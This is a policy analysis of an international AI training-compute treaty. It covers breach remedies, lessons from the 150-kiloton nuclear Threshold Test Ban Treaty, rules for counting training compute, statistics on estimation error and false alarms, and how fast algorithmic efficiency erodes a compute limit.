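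If B halts a run before completion, whether it has breached the treaty depends on how much compute the run has already used. If developers planned 3 × 10^26 FLOP and stop at 8 × 10^25, they have not crossed the line, and on the reasoning of the Danube judgment B has not breached the treaty unless the treaty also bans attempts or preparations. If they stop at 1.2 × 10^26, the breach has already occurred. Halting ends the breach but does not undo it, because the developers still have a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, which may be as capable as any model the cap was meant to prevent. A could fairly insist that B destroy the checkpoint, after which countermeasures would have little left to achieve.

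### What the draft AI treaty would allow

The legal rules above apply unless a treaty replaces them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, specifies in detail what follows a violation. It has the same training limits as the draft by Scher and colleagues. Its writers offer it as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law.

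A party that discovers a run above the limits must halt it and report it to a new International Superintelligence Agency. The clause contains no deadline for the report and no provision that a prompt report cures the violation. That is a weakness, because governments that expect to be punished for honest reports will be tempted to stay quiet.

If one party suspects another of a violation, it notifies that party, the agency's director-general and its Executive Council. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If that fails, the accuser may ask the council to help settle the matter or to order a challenge inspection of the suspected site. The accused must give inspectors access within 24 hours. The council has 15 members and approves inspections by simple majority. If it finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, require the offender to give up AI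 hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

Scher and colleagues give far more power to the two main rivals. Their council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, they let each country run its own verification programme and require the treaty's technical body to share everything it learns. Still, B could block an authoritative finding when A most needs one, leaving A to judge for itself.

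Protective Actions include cyber operations, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them when it has credible evidence that someone is working, or is about to work, towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits has that aim, so an accidental overshoot would formally meet the condition. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in emergencies. The action must end once the agency certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, but the Executive Council reviews it only after it has begun.

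This clause would allow the use of force, which countermeasures exclude. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that the speed of the threat may justify striking first. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and whether a state may act before one occurs is among the most disputed questions in international law. Treating a training run as an imminent armed attack would stretch even the view that a state may act first. The draft also applies the clause to states that never joined the agreement and so have not consented to it.

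A party may withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under the agency's control or disable them. After leaving, it remains exposed to Protective Actions.

The draft never lets A resume training because B has cheated. Its remedies all aim to stop B, because the draft assumes that a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone. On that premise, a second illegal run would only add to the danger. But the draft does not expressly exclude Article 60, so a state that wanted to stop complying could still try to invoke it.

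### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union had a numerical threshold for 14 years before either ratified it. They had banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in 1963 but kept testing underground, and radioactive material sometimes drifted across borders. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), the press counted seven American explosions above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973.

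President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wanted a success for their Moscow summit in July 1974, and they agreed the 150-kiloton limit in a hurried bargain. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised this to 150 after hearing overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen mostly because it disrupted the American weapons programme least.

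The limit did not apply until 31 March 1976. Until then both sides could test bigger weapons, and the United States set off explosions two to seven times the limit to collect data for its next generation of warheads. The director of one US weapons laboratory later testified that Washington assumed the Soviets had done the same. A compute treaty with a similar delay would give developers a reason to finish their largest runs before it took effect.

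### Slight, unintended breaches

Weapon designers could not predict the yield of a test exactly, so even an honest government might exceed the limit. In 1974 the Soviet side suggested an understanding about mistakes. Under the resulting understanding, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in full in its history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would examine each breach for signs of a general attempt to evade the treaty.

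The understanding limited how many slight, unintended breaches a side could have, but did not define "slight". Iklé, the director of the US arms control agency, complained in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1976) that it was too loose and would make compliance hard to monitor. He asked the White House to seek tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them, but the White House declined. In a 1976 memorandum, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, instructed the ambassador not to commit the United States to any particular size of permissible breach. He also confirmed that the United States would test at design yields right up to 150 kilotons. With imperfect predictions and no safety margin, some tests were bound to exceed that yield.

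### From seismic magnitude to yield

Each side had to estimate the other's yields from outside. Seismic stations recorded the ground waves from an explosion and converted their strength into a magnitude, and analysts then used a formula to turn that into a yield:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The United States worked out the constants A and B mainly from its own tests in Nevada, along with French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the signal. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cooler, so an explosion of the same size there looks bigger from a distance. The bias correction compensates for this difference. American scientists knew about the problem from a 1965 test in Alaska, where the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

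Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the correction greatly changes the estimated yield. If analysts leave out a magnitude bias b, their estimate is too high by a factor of 10^(b/B). The American constants were classified, but suppose for illustration that B is 0.75 and the true bias is 0.3. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then appear to be about 377 kilotons with no correction, and about 238 with half the proper correction.

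Something like the second error happened after the limit took effect in 1976. The US Air Force's monitoring centre soon reported several Soviet tests well above the limit. President Jimmy Carter's administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the accusations that followed.

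The estimates also had random error. Officials described them as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that about 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. This was possible but unlikely, because a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or lower. It was just as likely to be measured at 600 or higher, and a government planning to cheat could not choose the direction of the error.

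### Likely violations

The charge became public policy under President Ronald Reagan. In his January 1984 report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984), he acknowledged that the evidence on Soviet tests was ambiguous and that the government had reached no definitive conclusion, but he still reported a "likely violation" for a number of tests. The U.S. Government's *NSDD 161*, a presidential directive, repeated the finding based on evidence through 1984. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as established. Soviet state media dismissed a later round of charges in December 1985 as an "anti-Soviet song and dance" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*).

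Seismologists mostly sided with the Soviets. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the claims of cheating to a failure to account properly for the difference in geology. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reported in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that statistical studies found the Soviet tests consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons. With the best estimate of the bias, a few tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but no more than random scatter would produce. The OTA finding is harder to dismiss as advocacy than the argument of van der Vink and Paine, who were not neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan under an agreement with Soviet scientists.

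Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, told Congress that the government was reviewing its methods for estimating yields and that its finding of likely violations stood in the meantime. In 1988 the head of the arms control agency testified that the United States judged a violation likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He was treating A's inability to verify compliance as evidence against B. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush's administration dropped the charge of likely violations and said only that past evidence had suggested some tests were over the limit.

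The United States kept to the 150-kiloton limit throughout. It had no treaty in force to suspend, because neither side had ratified it, but both had announced that they would respect the limit, and both accepted a duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they had signed.

Reagan did abandon a different commitment, SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range missiles and bombers. It was also unratified, but from 1981 the United States promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Two AI rivals might adopt almost exactly this kind of arrangement. The US government concluded that the Soviets had deployed a forbidden new missile, the SS-25, among other violations. In June 1985 Reagan gave them more time to correct the violations. He ended American observance in May 1986, and that November the United States exceeded a SALT II limit by deploying one more bomber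 equipped for cruise missiles.

The United States accused the same rival of violating both agreements but gave up only one. The quality of the evidence may explain part of the difference, since it is easier to prove that a missile was deployed than that a test exceeded the yield limit. The United States probably also had little to gain from larger tests, if van der Vink and Paine are right that the limit barely hindered its weapons programme. A state's decision to leave an agreement over a breach may depend as much on what it wants to do afterwards as on the strength of its evidence.

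### The 1988 experiment and the 1990 protocol

Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens gives the yield. The administration expected an accuracy within a factor of 1.3. OTA thought that well-calibrated seismic methods could do about as well.

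In 1988 the two countries tried the method together, and several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation. The State Department insisted that the test had been within the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS agreed and reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. Both were probably right, because a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 will sometimes measure a 140-kiloton test at 160.

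New protocols followed in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. Each side now had to allow on-site inspection of any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons. Above 50 kilotons, the other side could use both the cable method and seismic monitoring. Because verification began at less than a quarter of the legal limit, neither side had to suspect a violation before inspecting a test. MIRI's drafters similarly propose supervising training runs well below the size they would prohibit.

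### What carries over to compute

A compute treaty would face several of the same problems. A would have to estimate B's compute from outside, using conversion factors derived largely from its own developers. If A chose those factors so as never to miss a violation, it would accuse B over legal runs, as happened with the Air Force panel's half-correction. A and B could reduce this risk by exchanging data on a few known runs. The 1974 treaty provided for such an exchange of test data, but only upon ratification, and the exchange did not take place until June 1988.

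Technology also weakened the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Designers got better at using small tests to predict how large warheads would behave, and more accurate missiles made large warheads less important. The same limit therefore restrained states less in 1990 than in 1974. Algorithms are improving much faster than warhead design did, so a compute limit would weaken sooner.

The nuclear treaty's allowance for slips is harder to justify in a compute treaty. A bomb designer could not stop an explosion halfway and learned the yield only afterward, whereas a developer can track a training run's compute as it accumulates and stop at any moment. Most overshoots will therefore come from a decision or from poor accounting. A compute treaty could still reasonably allow a small percentage for differences in counting.

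Seismic stations around the world readily detect any explosion of 150 kilotons, and the superpowers disputed only how large the tests were. By contrast, one state may not know that a training run took place in another. Governments also carried out the nuclear tests themselves, so it was clear that the state was responsible.

The greatest difference from the test ban is that a single violation of a compute treaty could matter much more. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted the factor-of-two uncertainty because they thought the Soviets would need a sustained series of illegal tests to gain a military advantage, and that the United States would notice a series. In AI, a single training run can produce the model the treaty was meant to prevent, and its owner can then copy it. Allowing one or two breaches a year did little harm under the test ban, but if a compute treaty did the same without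 limiting their size, one breach might be enough to defeat the treaty's purpose.

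## What counts towards the total, and how far off can an estimate be?

Before A can accuse B of training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the two states need to agree on which operations count. Suppose a company in B trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It abandons its first attempt at a student model after 2 × 10^25 and spends another 2 × 10^25 generating private training data. It then pre-trains the student with 6 × 10^25 and finishes it with reinforcement learning, which takes 1.5 × 10^25. Even with accurate measurements, the company could stay under the threshold by reporting 7.5 × 10^25, which counts only the last two stages, or 9.5 × 10^25, which adds the private data. Counting everything gives 1.65 × 10^26, well over the threshold.

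### Three sets of rules

California's SB 53 points to the lowest total. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, its definition lists only the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) point to the middle total, because they cover all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

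The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues works differently. It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and it applies its limits to each run separately. The figure to compare with the main limit would be the largest single run, here 6 × 10^25. (The draft's actual limit is 10^24, so it would ban this project several times over.)

| | SB 53 | EU guidelines | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
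|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | No rule | Do not count | Each is a separate run |
| Generating synthetic data | No rule | Counts, unless the data are public | No rule, but self-play is training |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No rule | Does not count | Separate run |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Separate limit of 10^23 FLOP per run |
| Continued training of an old model | Counts, along with the original run | Counts, along with the original run | Separate limit of 10^23 FLOP per run |
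| Merged models | No rule | Training of all the merged weights counts | No rule |
| Number precision | No conversion between formats | All operations count equally | The higher of the actual count and the 16-bit equivalent |

Much of the evidence on how much each choice changes the total comes from *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), which Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues wrote as outside experts for the Commission's research service.

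### Failed runs, synthetic data and distillation

The European Commission does not count failed experiments because they improve a model only through what people learn from them. Erben and colleagues agree, though they concede that abandoned branches use a lot of compute. An abandoned run can be as large as the one that replaces it, and counting it would then double the total. Hardware faults matter much less. While Meta trained Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, which lowered the cluster's efficiency by only about 1%.

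None of the three definitions mentions training that engineers discard and repeat. A treaty should address it, because the chips do the work twice but the final model benefits only once. The EU guidelines exclude one kind of repetition, redoing part of the forward calculation to save memory. Redoing the whole forward calculation adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, so the chips may perform a third more operations than the developer has to report.

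Generating synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model has produced, can take more compute than training on it. Under the EU rule, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. Using a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so if a model of the same size writes the samples, generation in this example takes 20 operations for every six used in training. The ratio can be far higher. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself, used 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues.

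The EU count excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data are public, because it may be impossible to tell them from other public data. A developer close to the threshold could therefore publish its synthetic data and subtract the compute used to make them, though this would also give the data to its rivals. The count also excludes the compute for synthetic data from failed experiments. Whether rejected samples count therefore depends on whether the developer used the rest of the batch, which an inspector would find hard to check.

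Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any synthetic data that could be reused to train other models. Otherwise, they argue, a company that makes its own data would report more compute than one that buys the same data elsewhere. But the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The exclusion would be risky in a treaty, because a state could shift much of its compute into data generation and stay under the limit.

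With distillation, all three texts leave the teacher's training out of the student's total. If the teacher took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the student 3 × 10^25, neither crosses the threshold, although producing the student took 1.2 × 10^26 in all. Counting the teacher's training would also give absurd results, because one teacher can have many students, and each student's total would include the full 9 × 10^25 even if it learned from only a few thousand answers. For a teacher that guides the student directly during training, Erben and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to count the operations used to guide the student but not those used to train the teacher.

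### Later training and merged models

Fine-tuning used to add little to a model's total training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that it took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model, about 1% of pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, post-training was about 20% of the total. Scher and colleagues set a limit of 10^23 FLOP for a post-training run and 10^24 for other runs. Even Llama 3's fine-tuning would have exceeded the post-training limit, so that limit is stricter than it may look next to the one for other runs.

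Reinforcement learning compute is also easy to undercount, because generating each token in the model's attempts takes compute, whether or not that token is used for training. A developer that estimates compute by multiplying parameters by the tokens it trained on will miss the discarded attempts.

Erben and colleagues would reduce paperwork by letting developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks for them. That is reasonable for a reporting law whose thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but in a breach trigger it would let a developer with a true total of 1.25 × 10^26 report 10^26.

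Developers can also build a new model by training an old one further. SB 53 and the EU guidelines both count the compute from the original run and the new training together. The treaty draft instead caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP per run, however much compute the original model took. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the cap is 1% of the original compute.

The compute behind a merged model is harder to count. Suppose a developer takes ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, and combines them into a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The total could be the sum, 10^26 FLOP, or the compute of the largest component, 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues prefer the largest component, because such a combination mostly pools abilities the models already had. They admit that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to several slightly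 smaller ones. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined weights. Rival states should probably do the same, even though the sum exaggerates what merging achieves, because counting only the largest component would leave nine-tenths of the compute in this example uncounted.

### Runs divided over time or between owners

If a rule applies to each run or each company separately, a developer can get around it by dividing the work. Suppose company X trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and sells the weights to company Y, which trains it further with 5 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the result appears to be a frontier model under SB 53. But the statute defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. On a plain reading, neither company meets this definition, so the model would have no developer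 with duties under the law.

The European Commission comes closer to closing this gap. It treats everything one developer does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model, before and after release. A different company that modifies the model normally takes over the legal duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Y used 71%, so it would meet this test, and the training behind the weights it bought would count towards its total. But if three successive owners each added 30% to the running total, it would more than double without any of them meeting the test. The one-third rule is only indicative, however, and the Commission can look at the individual case.

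The draft by Scher and colleagues limits each post-training run, but its training article has no rule for adding successive runs together. Ten runs of 10^23 FLOP would double the compute behind a model that started at 10^24. Inspectors could refuse to approve those runs, but runs below 10^22 need no approval, and 100 runs just under that size, one after another on the same model, would add up to nearly 10^24. The draft's hardware limit prevents this in practice, because the 16 H100s it allows outside monitored sites would take about two years to complete all 100.

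A treaty could deal with divided runs by counting all the compute that contributed to a model's current weights, regardless of who performed it or when. Compute used to train a shared ancestor would count once. If two companies separately extend the same 6 × 10^25 model by 10^25 each and then merge the results, the total is 8 × 10^25. Splitting a run between several data centres would not change the total, though it might make the run harder to find. Each state would have to require every developer, including those far below the limit, to keep compute records and pass them on with the weights.

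### 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less precise, but an H100 chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A cluster that could complete 5 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits could therefore complete about 10^26 at 8 bits in the same time. Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same number of operations differ only marginally in ability, whatever precision was used. This finding supports counting every operation equally, as the EU guidelines require.

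Scher and colleagues count either the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, but they do not define the equivalent. If it scales with the number of bits, as their measure of chip capacity does, an 8-bit operation counts as one and a 32-bit operation as two. Developers then could not lower their totals by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations.

SB 53 covers integer (whole-number) operations as well as floating-point ones. If developers moved to training with integers, a treaty that limited only floating-point operations might miss those runs. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with additions of one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues calculate that the factor of six in the usual formula might fall to 0.16 for such models, but they derived that number from energy use, and an addition is still an operation. Counting the operations a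 chip actually performs, as they advise, is safer than any conversion.

### Two ways to estimate a total

A developer can estimate training compute from the model, by multiplying active parameters by training tokens and then by six, or from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training achieves. One language model in the Commission's examples took 370,000 H100-hours to train. With a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

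An estimate based on the model's number of parameters and amount of training data is available before training begins and can separate one stage from another, but companies guard both figures closely. Outsiders are more likely to learn how many chips a company owns and how long they ran. However, chip time includes all computation, and Erben and colleagues point out that it doesn't show which operations served which purpose, so they advise against rules that exclude particular techniques.

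This matters more between rivals than in the EU. In the example at the start of the section, a treaty using the EU rules would count the project at 9.5 × 10^25 and allow it. A state that could see only the chips would estimate 1.65 × 10^26, which would look like evidence of a breach even if the estimate were perfect. Each exclusion makes the total a slightly better measure of what went into the model, but moves it further from what a rival can observe. A treaty should therefore have few exclusions and require separate records or separate clusters for the work it does exclude.

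### How large are the errors?

With full information, the errors are modest. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Erben and colleagues also compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They cite earlier research that found a gap of at most a factor of two even when analysts had to guess some inputs. Agreement between the methods is limited evidence of accuracy, because both can be wrong in the same direction and companies that disclose their details may not be typical.

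Utilisation is a large source of error in the hardware method. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models. For the model that took 370,000 H100-hours, that range alone gives estimates from 2.6 × 10^23 to 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Number precision can add another factor-of-two error.

Outsiders can do considerably worse. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations to train its Claude Opus 4 models. In the discussion under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, he cut this to roughly a quarter after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had taken less than 10^26. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, and now guesses 450 billion and 60. Because he derives the number of tokens from the number of parameters, an error in the parameters enters the total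 twice:

6 × parameters × (60 × parameters) = 6 × 60 × (4.5 × 10^11)² ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

If the new guess is right, neither of his original assumptions was wildly off, but together they put the model on the wrong side of 10^26.

The European Commission accepts a developer's own estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP may have used up to 1.17 × 10^26. If a treaty set a limit of 10^26 and allowed the same margin, a reported figure would have to be below about 7.7 × 10^25 to show that the run was within the limit.

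### False alarms at 10^26

Suppose A's estimates of B's runs have a standard deviation of a factor of two, so that about two-thirds of them fall between half and double the true value. This factor is an assumption, chosen between the factor of 1.4 for models with disclosed details and Nesov's fourfold revision. A's estimates would be less precise than the seismic estimates under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, where 95% of measurements fell within a factor of two.

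Errors of this kind multiply the true value, so the calculation uses logarithms. If the true compute is C, one standard deviation is a factor of s, and A acts on any estimate above T, then

chance that A acts = 1 − Φ(log(T/C) / log(s))

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For a lawful run of 7 × 10^25 and an action line of 10^26, T/C is 1.43. That is about half a standard deviation, so A will wrongly conclude that the run crossed the line 30% of the time. A run of 2 × 10^26 is one standard deviation above the line and will appear lawful 16% of the time.

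| One standard deviation | A acts on estimates above | Lawful run of 7 × 10^25 sets off an alarm | Run of 2 × 10^26 escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 10^26 | 30% | 16% |
| Factor of 2 | 2 × 10^26 | 6% | 50% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 10^26 | 9% | 0.4% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2% | 3% |

If A acts only on estimates above 2 × 10^26, it avoids most false alarms, but B then has an even chance of going undetected with a run at twice the limit. If A's error fell to a factor of 1.3, it could act on estimates above 1.2 × 10^26 and be wrong about either the compliant run or the run at twice the limit only 2% or 3% of the time.

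These are the odds for a single run, and B's developers will carry out many. If they complete ten lawful runs of 7 × 10^25 in a year and A's errors are independent, A has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm with an action line of 10^26. With a line of 2 × 10^26, the chance is still about half. If B also carries out one illegal run of 2 × 10^26, A should expect about three false alarms and 0.8 genuine ones with the lower line, so any given alarm is probably false. With the higher line, an alarm is still slightly more likely to be false than genuine.

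The errors may not be independent either. If A assumes that B's clusters run at 60% utilisation when they run at 30%, it will overestimate every run by a factor of two. Further estimates based on the same assumption won't correct the mistake, and may make A more confident in the wrong figure.

### How much margin should a treaty allow?

The margin depends on what risk of false alarms and missed violations the states will tolerate. Suppose they want at most a 5% chance of each, counting a false alarm as one for a run exactly at 10^26. If the estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of two, A can act only on estimates above 3.1 × 10^26, and it will reliably catch only runs above about 9.8 × 10^26, nearly ten times the limit. If the standard deviation is a factor of 1.3, the two figures fall to 1.5 × 10^26 and 2.4 × 10^26.

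A limit of 10^26 may therefore be about right for estimates made from outside if the states think models become dangerous at 10^27. If they think the danger starts at 2 × 10^26, that limit would give them little protection, and they would need either a much lower one or much better access to each other's records. The dangerous level is unknown, so the states have to add the allowance for estimation error to whatever margin they leave for that uncertainty.

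B has to leave a margin too. If A acts on estimates above 2 × 10^26 with an error of a factor of two, B must keep a run below about 4 × 10^25 to limit the risk of a false alarm to 1%. That is 60% less than the treaty allows. An honest B therefore has a reason to open its records, because more accurate estimates would let it use more of its allowance.

An outside estimate is too uncertain to release A from its promise by itself, but it could entitle A to ask for evidence. The treaty could let A demand B's chip logs, number format, utilisation figures and token counts whenever A's estimate exceeds, say, 5 × 10^25. A would often ask about lawful runs, so the treaty would have to make clear that a request is not an accusation. A could suspend its own restraint only if the records showed a total that exceeded 10^26 by more than the agreed margin of accounting error, or if B refused to produce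 the records. This margin might be 30% at first, as in the EU, and smaller once both sides had checked their methods on a few runs of known size.

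## How fast do better algorithms bring strong models below the line?

Even if A and B agreed on how to count training compute and knew exactly how much went into every model, their limit would restrain them less each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises when researchers design better networks, improve the training procedure or choose better data.

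If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

With g = 3, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after.

Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date, describes the same growth from the developer's side. Suppose B's developers train at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP every year, just under a limit of 10^26. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), their run three years from now will have an effective compute of about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Building the same model with today's methods would take almost 27 times the limit.

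Rearranging the formula gives the time for which a limit keeps a particular capability out of reach:

t = log(compute needed today ÷ limit) ÷ log(g)

A capability that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today will fall to a limit of 10^26 FLOP in 4.4 years if efficiency doubles every 16 months, but in only 1.3 years if efficiency grows sixfold a year. At the sixfold rate, efficiency gains would take less than four years to offset even the thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest ceilings in the draft treaties. The growth rate g therefore matters at least as much as the choice of limit, and researchers know it only roughly.

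### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and find the least compute that reaches it in successive years. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), using the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the target. By 2019 developers could match it with 1/44 of the compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or grown by a factor of 1.68 a year.

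*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) calculates that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress might vary about tenfold between an easy performance target and a hard one. When the target is easy, early models can soon reach it by using more compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. A treaty is meant to keep states from reaching hard targets, so the faster estimates are probably more relevant.

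For some time, the standard estimate was that the algorithmic efficiency of language models doubled every eight months, or grew by a factor of 2.83 a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published it in March 2024 after analysing hundreds of models, and it implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the criticism that developers with better methods also tended to have more compute, which makes the two influences hard to separate. Correcting for this might reduce the total by about a factor of ten.

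Both doubling times describe past progress. The first is for image classifiers, which no treaty would limit, and the data for the second end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

The current central estimate is a sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so they cannot show long trends. To get around this, the paper fits a single scale to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty on this scale should score about 50% on it. GPT-4, from March 2023, is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

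Ho and colleagues then relate a model's capability to its training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To separate k from b, the estimate uses families of models that a developer trained in several sizes with the same methods. Within a family only the compute differs, so the slope of capability against compute gives k. Three families had enough data, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), and their average k was 0.168.

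With k known, they could subtract the contribution of compute from the score of each leading model. The remainder, b, rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The plausible range for the yearly gain runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The range is wide mainly because k comes from only 12 models, four in each family. The estimated gain is about fourfold for the Llama 2 family, fivefold for the original Llama family and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues cannot explain the difference and trust the Llama 3.1 result least. Without it, the central estimate would be four or five instead of six.

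The rate could also be higher. The sixfold estimate is based on the most capable models of each period. Using the most efficient models instead (those with the highest b) raises the central estimate to ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. This may be the better figure for a treaty, because a state that wanted the strongest possible model under a fixed limit would copy the most efficient methods. The sixfold estimate also leaves out distilled models. A state that is behind could distill stronger foreign models and progress faster than either figure suggests.

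The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute were frozen, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. At the central estimate, two states that stopped increasing the size of their training runs would still progress at more than half their former rate, so an improvement that used to take one year would take almost two.

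These numbers describe average performance on benchmarks, many of them in mathematics and reasoning. The compute needed to train a model that can find software vulnerabilities or design a pathogen may fall at a different rate, and those abilities would matter more to a treaty than the average.

### How long would a limit of 10^26 hold?

The table applies the formula to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

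| Yearly gain | Basis | Compute needed after 1 year | After 3 years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Hernandez and Brown (16-month doubling) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.9 years |
| 2.8 | 2024 estimate for language models (8-month doubling) | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4.4 years |
| 3 | Estimate cited by MIRI | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
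| 9 | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |

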